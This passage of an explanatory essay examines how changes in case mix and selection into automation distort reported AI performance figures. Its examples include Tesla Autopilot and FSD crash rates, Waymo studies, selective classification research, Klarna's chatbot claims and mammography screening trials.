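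In the first quarter of 2021, for example, Tesla's figures work out to 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles on Autopilot and 48.8 in manual driving, so the Autopilot rate was 51% lower.

1. Call Autopilot's freeway rate f. Then 0.93 × f + 0.07 × 2.01 × f = 23.9, so f is about 22.3 and the rate on other roads is about 44.9.
2. At the 28% freeway mix, Autopilot's rate becomes 0.28 × 22.3 + 0.72 × 44.9 = 38.6.
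3. The same steps take the manual rate from 48.8 to about 49.4 (Goodall gives 49.5), because manual drivers' mix was already close to 28%.

Autopilot's advantage that quarter shrinks from 51% to 22%. Its average advantage across all eleven quarters falls from 43% to 10%, and Autopilot has the higher crash rate in two of them, the second quarter of 2019 (49.4 against 46.3) and the fourth quarter of 2019 (52.6 against 48.3).

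By Goodall's adjusted figures, Autopilot's advantage was about 2% over the first six quarters and 19% over the last five, a difference the average hides. Autopilot may have improved, but the increase may also reflect a change in the mix of driving. The calculation uses the early-2018 split between road types for every quarter, and the last five quarters began as the pandemic changed who was driving and where.

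Goodall sets out five assumptions. The ratio of 2.01 must hold for Tesla drivers, and for Autopilot as well as manual driving. The 28 cars, which drove mostly around Boston, must represent Tesla owners generally. Two cars on the same type of road must face the same risk, whatever the traffic. Roads with a 55 mph limit must count as freeways, though some are not. Finally, the volunteers' crashes must resemble the ones Tesla recorded, all of which set off an airbag or another restraint.

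The result depends heavily on the last assumption. Goodall used severe and police-reportable crashes together as the closest match. For airbag crashes alone, the volunteers' rate was slightly higher on freeways (29 per 100 million miles) than elsewhere (26). With that ratio Autopilot would keep its whole advantage, but the comparison is based on only about nine crashes. The average advantage disappears once other roads are about 2.3 times as dangerous as freeways.

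Goodall also adjusted for age, since Tesla owners are concentrated between 50 and 70. This raised the crash rates by about 11%. The adjustment matters when comparing these rates with the general public's, but not when comparing Autopilot with manual driving, because the same correction applies to both.

### Full Self-Driving (Supervised)

Tesla's newer system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, also handles city streets, but the driver must still watch the road. In November 2025 Tesla advertised seven times fewer major collisions with FSD, meaning crashes that set off an airbag or similar device. By November 2026 Tesla was claiming nine times fewer, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous critic of the company.

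Such multiples depend on the baseline. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, by the safety researcher Philip Koopman, gives highway figures from November 2025 of 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD, 5 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and 1.5 million for the average US vehicle. FSD therefore went 5.9 times as far between major collisions as the average US vehicle, but only 1.8 times as far as manually driven Teslas. Most of the larger multiple comes from other differences between Teslas and the average American car, which is over 12 years old. The 1.8 figure is the relevant one for a Tesla owner deciding whether to switch FSD on.

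The best published breakdown is in Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier supporting its application to sell FSD in Europe, and covers North American driving from January to October 2025. The bottom two rows here come from adding up Tesla's counts and applying standardisation.

| Road class | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD major collisions per million miles | Manual major collisions per million miles | Difference |
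|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | −45% |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | −69% |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | −50% |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | −40% |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 | −61% |
| All roads, at the manual mix | | | 0.262 | 0.507 | −48% |

FSD's collision rate is lower on every class of road, by 40 to 69%. The crude overall figure of 61% exaggerates the advantage, but FSD's advantage remains after adjusting for the mix of roads, unlike Autopilot's. In Kitagawa's decomposition, about 29% of the gap comes from the mix of roads and 71% from lower collision rates on the same kind of road.

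Some miles are easier than others even on the same class of road. Tesla warns in the dossier that its fleet figures do not control for traffic, weather, time of day or complicated situations such as construction zones, and that "residual confounding within road classes cannot be fully excluded." Drivers choose when to engage the system, and Koopman cites reports that it switches off in sun glare, which is also dangerous for human drivers.

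Suppose, for illustration, that some miles within each road class carry ten times the risk of the rest, and that they make up 20% of manual miles but 5% of FSD miles. FSD would then show 48% fewer collisions per mile without being any safer. Drivers would have to avoid using FSD on about three-quarters of the dangerous miles, which seems too many for selection to explain the whole gap, though milder selection could explain a good part of it. The drivers and cars may also differ. The FSD figures cover only cars with Tesla's newest computer, while the manual group appears to include older ones.

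The dossier also bears on Goodall's least certain number. Tesla's manual drivers had 3.5 times as many major collisions per mile off the highway as on it in 2025. If the same ratio had held between 2018 and 2021, Autopilot's adjusted crash rate would have been about a third higher than the manual rate. This is a stress test, not an estimate, because the road categories and the cars differ. But it suggests that Goodall's 10% was, if anything, too low.

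The mix can also make FSD look worse than it is. Between 2024 and 2025, the highway share of its miles fell from 68% to 63% as drivers used it on more city streets. Its overall rate of major collisions fell by 20%, but would have fallen by 26% if the mix had stayed the same. The 2024 rate is based on only 106 collisions, so neither percentage is precise, but the direction of the mix effect is clear. Motorhead similarly observed that city driving grew from 36% of FSD miles in Tesla's November 2025 report to 42% in its October 2026 report. At the dossier's collision rates, that shift alone would raise the overall rate by about 7%. It would not explain a larger rise, or a rise on highways alone.

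### Which criticisms concern the mix

On 28 May 2026 Reuters published an investigation by Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy into Tesla's self-driving technology and its safety statistics. Former employees who had labelled video from Tesla's cars described crashes into a concrete wall and near misses with children. Their accounts show that such failures happen, but not how often. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal took the statistical criticisms to the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, in a letter of 16 June (Senator Markey's office, 2026). They object to claims by Tesla's leaders that Full Self-Driving (FSD) is "10x safer" than a human driver.

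Standardisation can deal with the criticisms about who or what is in each group, if the data exist, but no reweighting will fix the ones about what counts as a crash. The table combines the senators' points with one from Koopman about easier miles.

| Criticism | Kind of problem | Distorts the ratio to the US average? | Distorts the ratio to manual Teslas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teslas are newer than the average US car | Mix of vehicles | Yes | Less, though FSD cars may be newer |
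| Drivers use FSD on easier miles | Mix of miles | Yes | Yes |
| Tesla counts airbag crashes, but the US baseline counts cars towed away | Definition | Yes | No |
| Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if it was active in the last 5 seconds | Definition | Yes | Yes |
| A badly damaged car may send no data | Missing cases | Yes | Only if it happens more in one group |

The third criticism most weakens Tesla's headline multiple. Many cars are towed after crashes in which no airbag deploys. The US baseline includes these milder crashes, but Tesla leaves them out of its own count. The senators point out that Tesla could have used the separate category for airbag crashes in federal data.

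The five-second rule is more debatable. Tesla justifies it by saying that drivers need time to notice a hazard and take over. The federal crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. A longer window would catch more crashes that FSD set in motion, but also some that it had nothing to do with. The rule matters because the FSD group has far fewer collisions than the manual group. Moving 50 collisions from the manual group to the FSD group would raise FSD's 382 by 13% and lower the manual group's 12,668 by 0.4%.

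Koopman also found a sign that Tesla's drivers or roads differ from the average. Off the highway, pre-2014 Teslas without modern safety features went 776,000 miles per major collision, against 505,000 for the average US vehicle. These cars have no FSD and are about as old as the average car, so the difference comes from the drivers, the places they live, or the way Tesla counts. Koopman concludes that a like-for-like comparison might or might not show FSD to be more dangerous than manual driving. That was a fair conclusion from the November 2025 report. The road-class figures in the dossier make it less likely that FSD is more dangerous, but don't rule it out.

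### Waymo's benchmarks

Waymo's taxis have no human driver who could leave the easy miles to the car and take the hard ones. Waymo chooses which cities and streets to serve, but researchers can compare its cars with human drivers in the same places. According to Jang (2026), *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Waymo reported 170.7 million driverless miles up to December 2025 and 200 million by February 2026.

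That paper summarises a study of insurance claims by Di Lillo and colleagues, who compared 25.3 million Waymo miles with a human-driver baseline calibrated by zip code. Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. Against only the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%. The same change of baseline cuts Tesla's multiple from 5.9 to 1.8 but barely changes Waymo's result. However, the injury figure is based on only two claims, and the researchers worked with Waymo.

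The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, has a more independent estimate. Its researchers, led by Eric Teoh, found that Waymo had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in the same areas and years (reported in Jang, 2026, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*). The reduction in insurance claims was larger, but the two measures differ because a claim requires someone to hold Waymo liable.

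Comparing AI and human drivers in the same places removes a bias against the AI. City streets have more crashes per mile than freeways, so comparing an automated city taxi with the national average for human drivers makes the taxi look worse than it should. In an earlier study, Goodall found that other vehicles hit automated cars from behind at five times the rate for human-driven cars, and attributed much of the difference to automated cars doing more of their driving in cities.

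Waymo researchers Kusano and colleagues found that, over 56.7 million miles, collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most of any crash type. Jang's *Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares how crashes divide among types for driverless cars and human drivers, which requires no mileage data and so can include every operator. The share of crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For single-vehicle crashes, the ratio was 0.19 to 0.56.

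Shares of crashes are easy to misread because they must add up to 100%. If some types of crash decline more than the rest, the rest make up a larger share, even if they also became rarer. With 68% fewer crashes per mile overall, a type could double its share and still happen 36% less often. So a headline that some type of crash is "twice as common among robotaxis" may describe an improvement.

Jang also found a mismatch in definitions that makes the AI look worse. Fleet operators tow any of their cars that cannot resume driving, whatever the damage. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, and only the other vehicle was towed in 159. Reversing crashes appear 10.3 times as prominent among driverless cars as among human drivers if any tow counts as a sign of severity, but no reversing crashes remain if only the other party's tow counts.

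These results apply to the places where Waymo drives. More than 90% of the 116 million miles in Jang's insurance paper were driven in three metropolitan areas, and adding a city with snow or different junctions would change the mix of cases again.

### When to leave the mix alone

Holding a variable fixed is a mistake if the AI itself changed it. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that in a Simpson reversal, you can never tell from the numbers alone whether the total or the subgroups give the right answer, because that depends on what caused what. The invented table below is an example.

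| | Cases before | Success rate before | Cases after | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 90% | 50 | 92% |
| Group B | 800 | 75% | 950 | 76% |
| All | 1,000 | 78% | 1,000 | 76.8% |

Both groups improved, but the total fell by 1.2 points. With the old mix of cases, the new rates would give a total of 79.2%, a gain of 1.2 points.

Suppose group A consists of business customers, and fewer of them wrote in because it was August. The AI didn't cause that change, so the standardised figure of 79.2% is the fair one. Now suppose instead that group A consists of cases passed on to a senior adviser, and that the AI passes on 50 cases where staff used to pass on 200. That change is part of the AI's effect on the service, so the fall to 76.8% is the true result. Standardising would treat the customers who no longer reach an adviser as if they still did.

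To separate a change in mix from a change in performance, an analyst holds fixed the factors that affect the result and were settled before the AI acted, such as the customer's language or the product they bought. Whether the case went to staff, whether the customer stayed in the chat and how long the conversation lasted are all settled afterwards, so they are part of the outcome. A common mistake is to let the AI decide which cases count as "hard", because a change in the AI can then change which cases fall into each group. A deployer can avoid this by having people label a sample of cases from both periods without knowing which period each case came from.

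The rule also applies to the original help desk. If the mix shifted because more people had easy questions, 72.8% is the right figure to compare with 78%. If customers with hard questions gave up because of the chatbot, 72.8% is too favorable, and the desk should count their cases as failures.

For cars, whether to hold road type fixed depends on the question. Road type is mostly settled before a driver engages FSD, so a comparison of whether FSD makes a given mile safer should hold it fixed. But if the system makes long trips less tiring, owners may drive more. A study of whether owners with FSD crash less often in a year should therefore count all their crashes, on every road and in every mode. Tesla could run that study by offering the system to a random half of willing owners and comparing the two halves. This would avoid having to classify miles as easy or hard, or to determine whether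 FSD was on five seconds before impact.

Occupancy raises the same problem, because a driverless taxi between fares has nobody in it to injure. In Jang's data, 52% of crashed driverless cars were empty. Among crashes that passed a severity threshold, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless ones and 66% of comparable human ones. The share was 44% for occupied driverless cars, so occupancy accounts for about 42% of the gap. Here too, whether to adjust depends on the question. A city predicting its casualties should use the unadjusted figure, because empty cars really do spare people from injury. An engineer studying how violent the crashes are should adjust it. Jang notes that the adjustment introduces a new selection effect, because occupied taxis may travel different routes at different times.

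A decomposition can also label a difference in performance as "composition". *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which online workers answered multiple-choice questions alone and then again after seeing an AI's answer. The experiment randomly assigned workers to GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both models from 2024. Accuracy rose from 61% to 82% overall, and the gain was 8.1 points larger with GPT-4o. The researchers sorted the answers into four groups, according to whether the worker's first answer was right and whether the AI's was, so the group sizes depended partly on how often the AI was right. They then gave both deployments the same success rate within each group and let only the group sizes differ, which reproduced about 93% of the 8.1-point gap, with an interval from 68% to 148%.

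This calculation groups cases by whether the AI was right. GPT-4o was right 88% of the time, against 79% for Llama, so its better mix of cases reflects its better performance, and Kong and colleagues call this the effect of capability. A seller of the weaker model would therefore be misleading buyers by quoting the result as proof that the gap is almost entirely a matter of mix. The calculation tests only whether workers treated the two assistants differently, and Kong and colleagues found no sign that they did.

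The mix of incoming questions should matter little here, because workers were assigned at random. But the groups were not perfectly balanced. GPT-4o's advantage in final accuracy was only 5.6 points, which implies that its workers had done about 2.5 points worse on their own. The researchers also dropped 685 of 2,884 pairs of answers because the AI had not given a definite recommendation. Whether it does so depends on the model, so the comparison covers only the questions on which each model gave one.

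## Check which cases were given to the automated system

Kong and colleagues could compare only the questions on which the AI gave a definite recommendation, and most deployment figures have a similar limit. Selection into automation is the process that determines which cases the AI handles, whether by rule, model confidence or human choice. Success rates for the AI and for the staff each describe only the cases they handled.

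### How a case reaches the AI

Some deployers use fixed rules to decide which cases go to the AI, based on something known at the start, such as the customer's language or the topic of the question. Airbnb's 2025 limits on country and language are an example. Such rules are blunt, but an analyst can apply today's rule to last year's cases to see how staff did on the kind of case the AI now handles.

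A confidence threshold selects cases after the system has answered them. The system gives each answer a confidence score, and the deployer releases the answer only if the score is high enough. If the answers and scores are saved, an analyst can check which answers would have been released at any other threshold. But a new version of the model will give high scores to different cases, so the group it handles can change suddenly even if the threshold stays the same.

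It is hardest to reconstruct how cases were assigned when people chose whether to use the automated system. Tesla's drivers, for example, choose when to switch on Full Self-Driving, and disability advocates get past the Social Security phone bot by repeating a key word. A customer may ask for a human because the problem is complicated or because the last chat went badly. The deployer's records will usually show the request but not the reason.

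Many deployers use all of these at once. A help desk may bar the bot from fraud cases, let it answer the rest only when it is confident, and offer a button to reach a human.

### Coverage against accuracy

If the confidence scores are reliable, the AI does best on the cases with the highest scores, and its success rate falls as the deployer lets it take more cases. Suppose the AI settles 95% of easy cases, 80% of medium ones and 30% of hard ones, while human staff settle 80% of medium cases and 50% of hard ones. Out of 1,000 cases, 600 are easy, 200 are medium and 200 are hard.

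| Cases the bot takes | Coverage | Bot's success rate | Staff's success rate | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 95% | 65% | 83% |
| Easy and medium | 80% | 91.25% | 50% | 83% |
| Everything | 100% | 79% | n/a | 79% |

The last column is the one that matters to customers. It comes from the same identity as every other rate:

overall success = coverage × the AI's success on the cases it keeps + (1 − coverage) × the staff's success on the rest

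Raising the bot's coverage from 60% to 80% doesn't change the overall success rate, because the bot and the staff are equally good at medium cases. Going from 80% to 100% lowers it by four points, because the bot is worse at hard ones. A deployer choosing a threshold therefore needs to know how the two compare on the cases that would move from staff to the bot, which can't be worked out from their average success rates.

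The averages are unsafe to compare. In the second row the bot leads the staff by 41 points, although it is no better than they are at medium cases and worse at hard ones. If the deployer moved the medium cases back to human staff, as in the first row, the bot's rate would rise from 91.25% to 95% and the staff's from 50% to 65%. Both teams could report an improvement, even though the same 830 customers out of 1,000 would have got what they needed.

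This is the Will Rogers effect. Rogers, an American comedian, is supposed to have joked that when people left Oklahoma for California, they raised the average intelligence of both states. In 1985, Alvan Feinstein and colleagues named a pattern in cancer statistics after him. Better scans had found hidden spread in some patients, who therefore moved from an early-stage group to a late-stage one. They had been the sickest in the first group and were the healthiest in the second, so survival improved in both without any patient living longer. Both averages improve only when the cases that move do worse than the average of the group they leave and better than the average of the group they join.

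The effect can also make AI look worse. Suppose the bot improves until it settles 85% of medium cases, and the deployer gives those cases back to it. The bot's success rate falls from 95% to 92.5% and the staff's falls from 65% to 50%, but the overall rate rises from 83% to 84%. A journalist who saw only the separate charts for the bot and the staff would report that service got worse after the company expanded its use of AI.

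### Which groups lose when a model holds back

In selective classification, a model skips the cases it is unsure about. This works as intended on average. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa et al., 2020) examines how it affects particular groups.

The researchers used five datasets in which earlier work had shown that models rely on a misleading cue. For example, doctors usually treat fluid around the lung with a tube, so a model trained on chest X-rays can learn to look for the tube and miss the fluid in patients without one, who may be undiagnosed. They formed a group for every combination of correct answer and cue, trained ordinary models without group labels, and raised the confidence threshold step by step.

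| Dataset | What the model predicts | Misleading cue | Worst group's accuracy as the model answers fewer cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (photos) | Hair colour | Gender | Falls |
| Waterbirds (photos) | Water bird or land bird | Background | Mixed |
| CheXpert-device (X-rays) | Fluid around the lung | Tube or other support device | Mixed |
| CivilComments (text) | Whether a comment is toxic | Mention of Christianity | Mixed |
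| MultiNLI (sentence pairs) | Whether one sentence follows from another | Negation words | Rises slowly |

Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, the mildest case, the worst group's accuracy went from 65% to 75% when the model answered only half the questions, while the next-worst group's went from 77% to 95%. The error rate fell by less than a third in the worst group and by more than three-quarters in the next-worst, and the accuracy gap between them grew from 12 points to 20.

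The explanation lies in what Jones and colleagues call the margin. For each case, take the model's confidence, and put a minus sign in front if the answer is wrong. A confident right answer has a large positive margin, a confident wrong answer has a large negative one, and hesitant answers sit near zero. A threshold τ removes everything between −τ and τ. If F(x) is the share of cases with a margin of x or less, the accuracy on what remains is

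accuracy(τ) = (1 − F(τ)) ÷ (F(−τ) + 1 − F(τ))

which is the confident right answers divided by all the confident answers. Take an invented group of 100 people for whom the model is right 40 times, 10 of them confidently, and wrong 60 times, 25 of them confidently. Before the threshold its accuracy is 40%. Afterwards it is 10 out of 35, or 29%. The threshold has thrown away three-quarters of the right answers and a little over half of the wrong ones, because this group's margins centre below zero and a right answer is usually a hesitant one.

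Jones and colleagues prove a general version. If the margins are symmetrically distributed and meet a technical condition that the normal distribution satisfies, raising the threshold always improves accuracy for a group that starts at 50% or above and always worsens it for one that starts below. The worst group in CelebA started below 50%. The theorem does not cover the mixed results, where the margins were lopsided, and the researchers leave those open.

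They also checked whether the model's choice of which cases to answer was at least neutral between groups. For each confidence threshold, they built a benchmark with the same number of right and wrong answers as the real system, drawn at random without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse than the benchmark on the group with the lowest accuracy. The benchmark is harder to beat when the accuracy gap between groups is larger before the model declines any cases.

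As a remedy, they tested training the model with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups before any threshold was applied, and raising the threshold then improved accuracy for the worst group too, at roughly the benchmark's rate. But the trainer must know which group each training example belongs to, and a deployer that buys its model from someone else may not be able to retrain it.

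The study used datasets where models were known to fail, so its results show what can happen, not how often it does. It also measured only the cases the model answered. It left to future work what happened to the cases the model did not answer, and whether those came more often from some groups than others.

### Language models and agents

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines how much human review an AI agent needs before the combined system reaches a set reliability. The researchers work at Scale AI, which sells AI data and evaluation services. Their test case is the clinical audit. An agent reads a patient's record, answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan, and states how confident it is. The answer stands if that confidence meets a threshold and otherwise goes to a clinician.

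The researchers ran 16 systems on the same 750 cases, chose each confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. For the systems to qualify at a target of 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, apparently because Sonnet 5's confidence levels better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. The number of usable thresholds also varied, since Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five confidence levels across all its cases and GPT-5.4-mini gave 36.

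Nobody reviewed the escalated audits, so these results depend on an assumption about how often reviewers would get them right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed 90%, and they warn that a stricter policy may send reviewers systematically harder cases. By the identity above, every ten points below 90% would lower the reliability of GPT-5.4's system by 3.9 points and Sonnet 5's by 3.0 points. The thresholds included a safety margin of five points, which GPT-5.4's system would use up if reviewers were right about 77% of the time. For this reason, the researchers report the lowest reviewer success rate at which each system would still qualify.

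The 76% target is the minimum accuracy that the combined system must meet with statistical confidence. With the safety margin, the researchers chose thresholds that gave an estimated reliability of at least 81%. If reviewers really are right 90% of the time, a hospital that sent them every case would get 90% accuracy, so a system at 81% gives up nine percentage points to save clinicians' time. Readers should know that this trade was a choice, though it may be a sensible one for a retrospective audit.

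Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, study a loop in which one model writes an answer, another scores it, and the first tries again if the score is too low. They prove that raising the score threshold does not always reduce errors among released answers. For example, if a correct first attempt scores 0.85, a threshold of 0.8 releases it, but a threshold of 0.9 triggers another attempt, which may be wrong but score 0.95 and be released.

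In the proposed method, experts grade a sample of the answers that would go out, and the organisation approves only settings for which it can conclude from the grades, with a chosen level of confidence, that the error rate is below a limit. On questions about financial reports with a 5% limit, the share of tasks the AI handled rose from 2.50% to 24.17% as the experts graded more answers, while the error rate among released answers stayed around 1.20%. The AI itself did not change. It handled more tasks because the organisation had more evidence about which answers it could trust, so an automation rate can rise without the model improving, and it can be low even when the model is good.

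The guarantee covers only released answers. Even at the end, experts handled about three-quarters of the tasks. The method also treats the experts' judgement as correct by definition, so it doesn't measure their error rate. If a deployer advertised "1.2% errors" on this basis, the figure would cover only the remaining quarter or so of the tasks, which the system itself had selected.

### Klarna's two minutes

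In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna published widely quoted figures on its AI customer service assistant. According to the press release, Klarna (2024), the assistant held 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's customer service chats. Klarna also said that the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, matched human agents on customer satisfaction and had cut repeat inquiries by 25%, and that customers now settled their business in under 2 minutes, compared with 11 before.

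The coverage figure comes with its denominator and is reasonably clear. The drop from 11 minutes to 2 is much harder to interpret, because the two averages probably describe different chats. If the 11-minute average covered all chats before the launch, it included the long and messy ones. The 2-minute average covers the chats the assistant handled. Direct Selling News reported that Klarna's customers could still choose a live agent, and people with long, messy problems are presumably the most likely to do that. How much this matters depends on how long the chats the assistant now handles took before the launch, which Klarna didn't include in its announcement. The table shows some possibilities, assuming that staff take as long as before on the third of chats they keep.

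| What the assistant's chats took before | What the staff's chats take | Time saved on the assistant's chats | New average for all chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 minutes | 11 minutes | 9 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 8 minutes | 17 minutes | 6 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 23 minutes | 3 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 29 minutes | None | 11 minutes |

Every row fits the published figures. Even in the top row, where the assistant took an ordinary selection of chats, the average customer's time fell to 5 minutes, not 2.

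Klarna's staffing claim allows a rough check. At 11 minutes each, 2.3 million conversations would take about 420,000 hours, or a month's work for some 2,600 people at 160 hours apiece. Klarna claimed the assistant did the work of 700 people, which is about three minutes of staff time per conversation. Agents may have been handling about four chats at once, the assistant may have taken the shorter ones, or both may be true. Multiplying nine minutes saved by 2.3 million chats therefore doesn't give the labour saved.

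The wording of a statistic matters too. Klarna wrote that customers resolve their errands in under two minutes, while Fortune (2024) wrote that the average conversation lasts two minutes. If a customer gives up after two minutes, the conversation counts towards the average length but shouldn't count as a resolved errand.

The satisfaction score has the same weakness. If the assistant got the simpler questions, its customers should have been happier than the customers the staff served, so equal scores might mean that the assistant did worse on comparable cases. The 25% drop in repeat inquiries would be better evidence if it covers every customer, since reassigning chats alone cannot change a company-wide total, but weaker if it compares the assistant's chats with the staff's.

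The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025) quotes Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who said in May 2025 that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service and that "what you end up having is lower quality". He promised that customers who wanted a human would always get one. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna began testing a scheme that lets remote workers log in when they like, and hoped it would eventually replace its remaining few thousand outsourced agents.

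Klarna kept its chatbot, although headlines at the time suggested otherwise. heise online's *After AI offensive* pointed out that Klarna had never left its customers with AI alone, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company would still not replace most employees who left. The Star's *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) was still repeating the 11-minute and 2-minute resolution times that September, a year and a half after the launch.

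Siemiatkowski's remark about quality carries some weight because he had little reason to admit a problem. But it doesn't show that the assistant handled its chats badly. Quality could also have fallen because Klarna had reduced the staff who dealt with everything else, and the published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

Klarna's later figures are about money rather than time. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski said the assistant did the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved about $60 million, according to CXM (2025). Earlier that year Klarna reported that customer service cost $0.19 per transaction, down 40% from $0.32 two years before, with satisfaction steady (Customer Experience Dive). But the assistant launched about halfway through those two years. According to the newsletter Fintech Takes, which used Klarna's stock market filing, customer service and operations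 costs fell 16% in 2023, before the launch, from $287 million to $240 million, and 15% in 2024, with the assistant in use, to $203 million. Cost per transaction also falls when customers use Klarna for more small purchases that never lead to a question.

Klarna (2026) reports that customer service and operations cost $58 million in the second quarter of 2026, up from $51 million a year earlier. Over the same period, the value of purchases grew by 18% and the number of active customers by 8%. Service costs therefore fell by about 4% per dollar spent through Klarna but rose by about 5% per customer, and the company could publicize either figure. The announcement doesn't give the share of chats handled by the automated system or the resolution time.

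To test the original claim fairly, Klarna could have sent a random half of new chats to the assistant and the other half to staff, and counted every chat in the group where it started, including those the assistant later passed on. It could then have timed each chat from the customer's first message until they stopped needing help. Or it could have launched the assistant in some of its 23 markets a few months before the others. Without either test, the next best option is to sort chats from before and after the launch by the reason given in the customer's first message, then compare times within each reason, including chats handled by staff.

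### Two mammography studies

Breast cancer screening has evidence from both a study in which doctors chose when to use AI and a trial that assigned its use at random. In much of Europe, two radiologists read every mammogram.

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for breast cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) describes the German PRAIM study, which covered 463,094 women at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The 119 radiologists chose whether to use the AI software for each examination. The software marks scans that look normal and prompts a second look when a radiologist is about to clear a scan it has classified as highly suspicious. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers used the software, which was the case for 260,739 women.

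Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back slightly fewer women for further tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

Radiologists chose when to use the AI, which was a problem for the analysis. If they had used it mainly for scans that looked straightforward, the AI group would have included more healthy women and fewer detected cancers, making the software look useless. Using it mainly for puzzling scans would have had the opposite effect. Eisemann and colleagues therefore weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched on which radiologists had read them and on what the AI predicted. Adjusting for the AI's prediction is legitimate here because the prediction depends only on the image and the same software scored both groups.

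Weighting can balance only recorded factors. If radiologists picked examinations because of something unrecorded in the patient's history, or used the software on days when they had more time, the 17.6% partly reflects those choices. Including 460,000 women doesn't reduce this kind of bias, which would be as large in a sample of 4,600.

The Swedish trial, MASAI, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual two readers. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 went to two radiologists and the rest went to one. So MASAI also had strong selection into automation, but here the researchers compared all the women in one arm with all the women in the other.

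| | AI-supported arm | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The detection and workload figures come from Hernström and colleagues (2025), and the follow-up from Gommers and colleagues (2026). Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI arm, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both arms. The AI arm had 12% fewer cancers found between screenings, but this could be chance, as the confidence interval runs from a 35% drop to an 18% rise. Those cancers are the best check on whether a lighter reading of low-risk scans misses anything, because they turn up in women whom screening had cleared. The AI arm's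 total includes them however the scan was read.

If the Swedish researchers had published separate success rates for single readers and pairs of readers, the pairs would have found far more cancers per scan. That would not have shown that pairs read scans better, because single readers saw the low-risk scans and pairs saw the high-risk ones. MASAI tested only one product in one country's screening programme. It also measured the combined effect of sorting the scans and showing radiologists what the AI had flagged, so it cannot separate the two.

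### What happens to the remaining cases

The remaining cases, those left to human staff, are usually harder on average because the AI handles the easy ones. Suppose that in the 1,000-case help desk an easy case takes a person 5 minutes, a medium one 10 and a hard one 30. Before the bot is introduced, staff need 11,000 minutes a month, or 11 minutes a case. If the bot then handles all the easy and medium cases, its coverage is 80%, but the 200 hard cases still take staff 6,000 minutes, so their workload falls by only 45%.

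A manager who read "80% automated" and cut staff hours by 80% would have 2,200 staff minutes for 6,000 minutes of work. Customers with the hardest problems would then wait longest. Staff would also appear to perform worse because their average handling time would have risen from 11 minutes to 30, and a bonus scheme that still used the old target would penalize them.

There is little good data on how often this happens. The Klarna figures above don't include the time or success rate for chats that staff still handle, and the two 2026 studies of agents used assumed values for their reviewers' performance instead of measurements. Waits on the Social Security telephone line fell while automation grew, but extra staff and the end of a surge in calls help explain the drop.

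At least one study has measured lost skills directly. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four centres in Poland where doctors had begun to use AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. It compares only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. The fall was six percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

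This is a before-and-after comparison, so the patients may have differed, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The centres also got busier, with total examinations (including those done with AI) rising from 795 to 1,382. Hurried doctors may miss more even if they have lost no skill. A loss of skill is plausible, but nobody yet knows how large or lasting it is.

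A deployer can check most of this on its own cases by sending a small random share of the bot's cases, say 5%, to staff instead. At the help desk, that is 40 cases a month. This compares the bot and the staff on similar cases more reliably than reweighting can, and it keeps the staff in practice on ordinary work.

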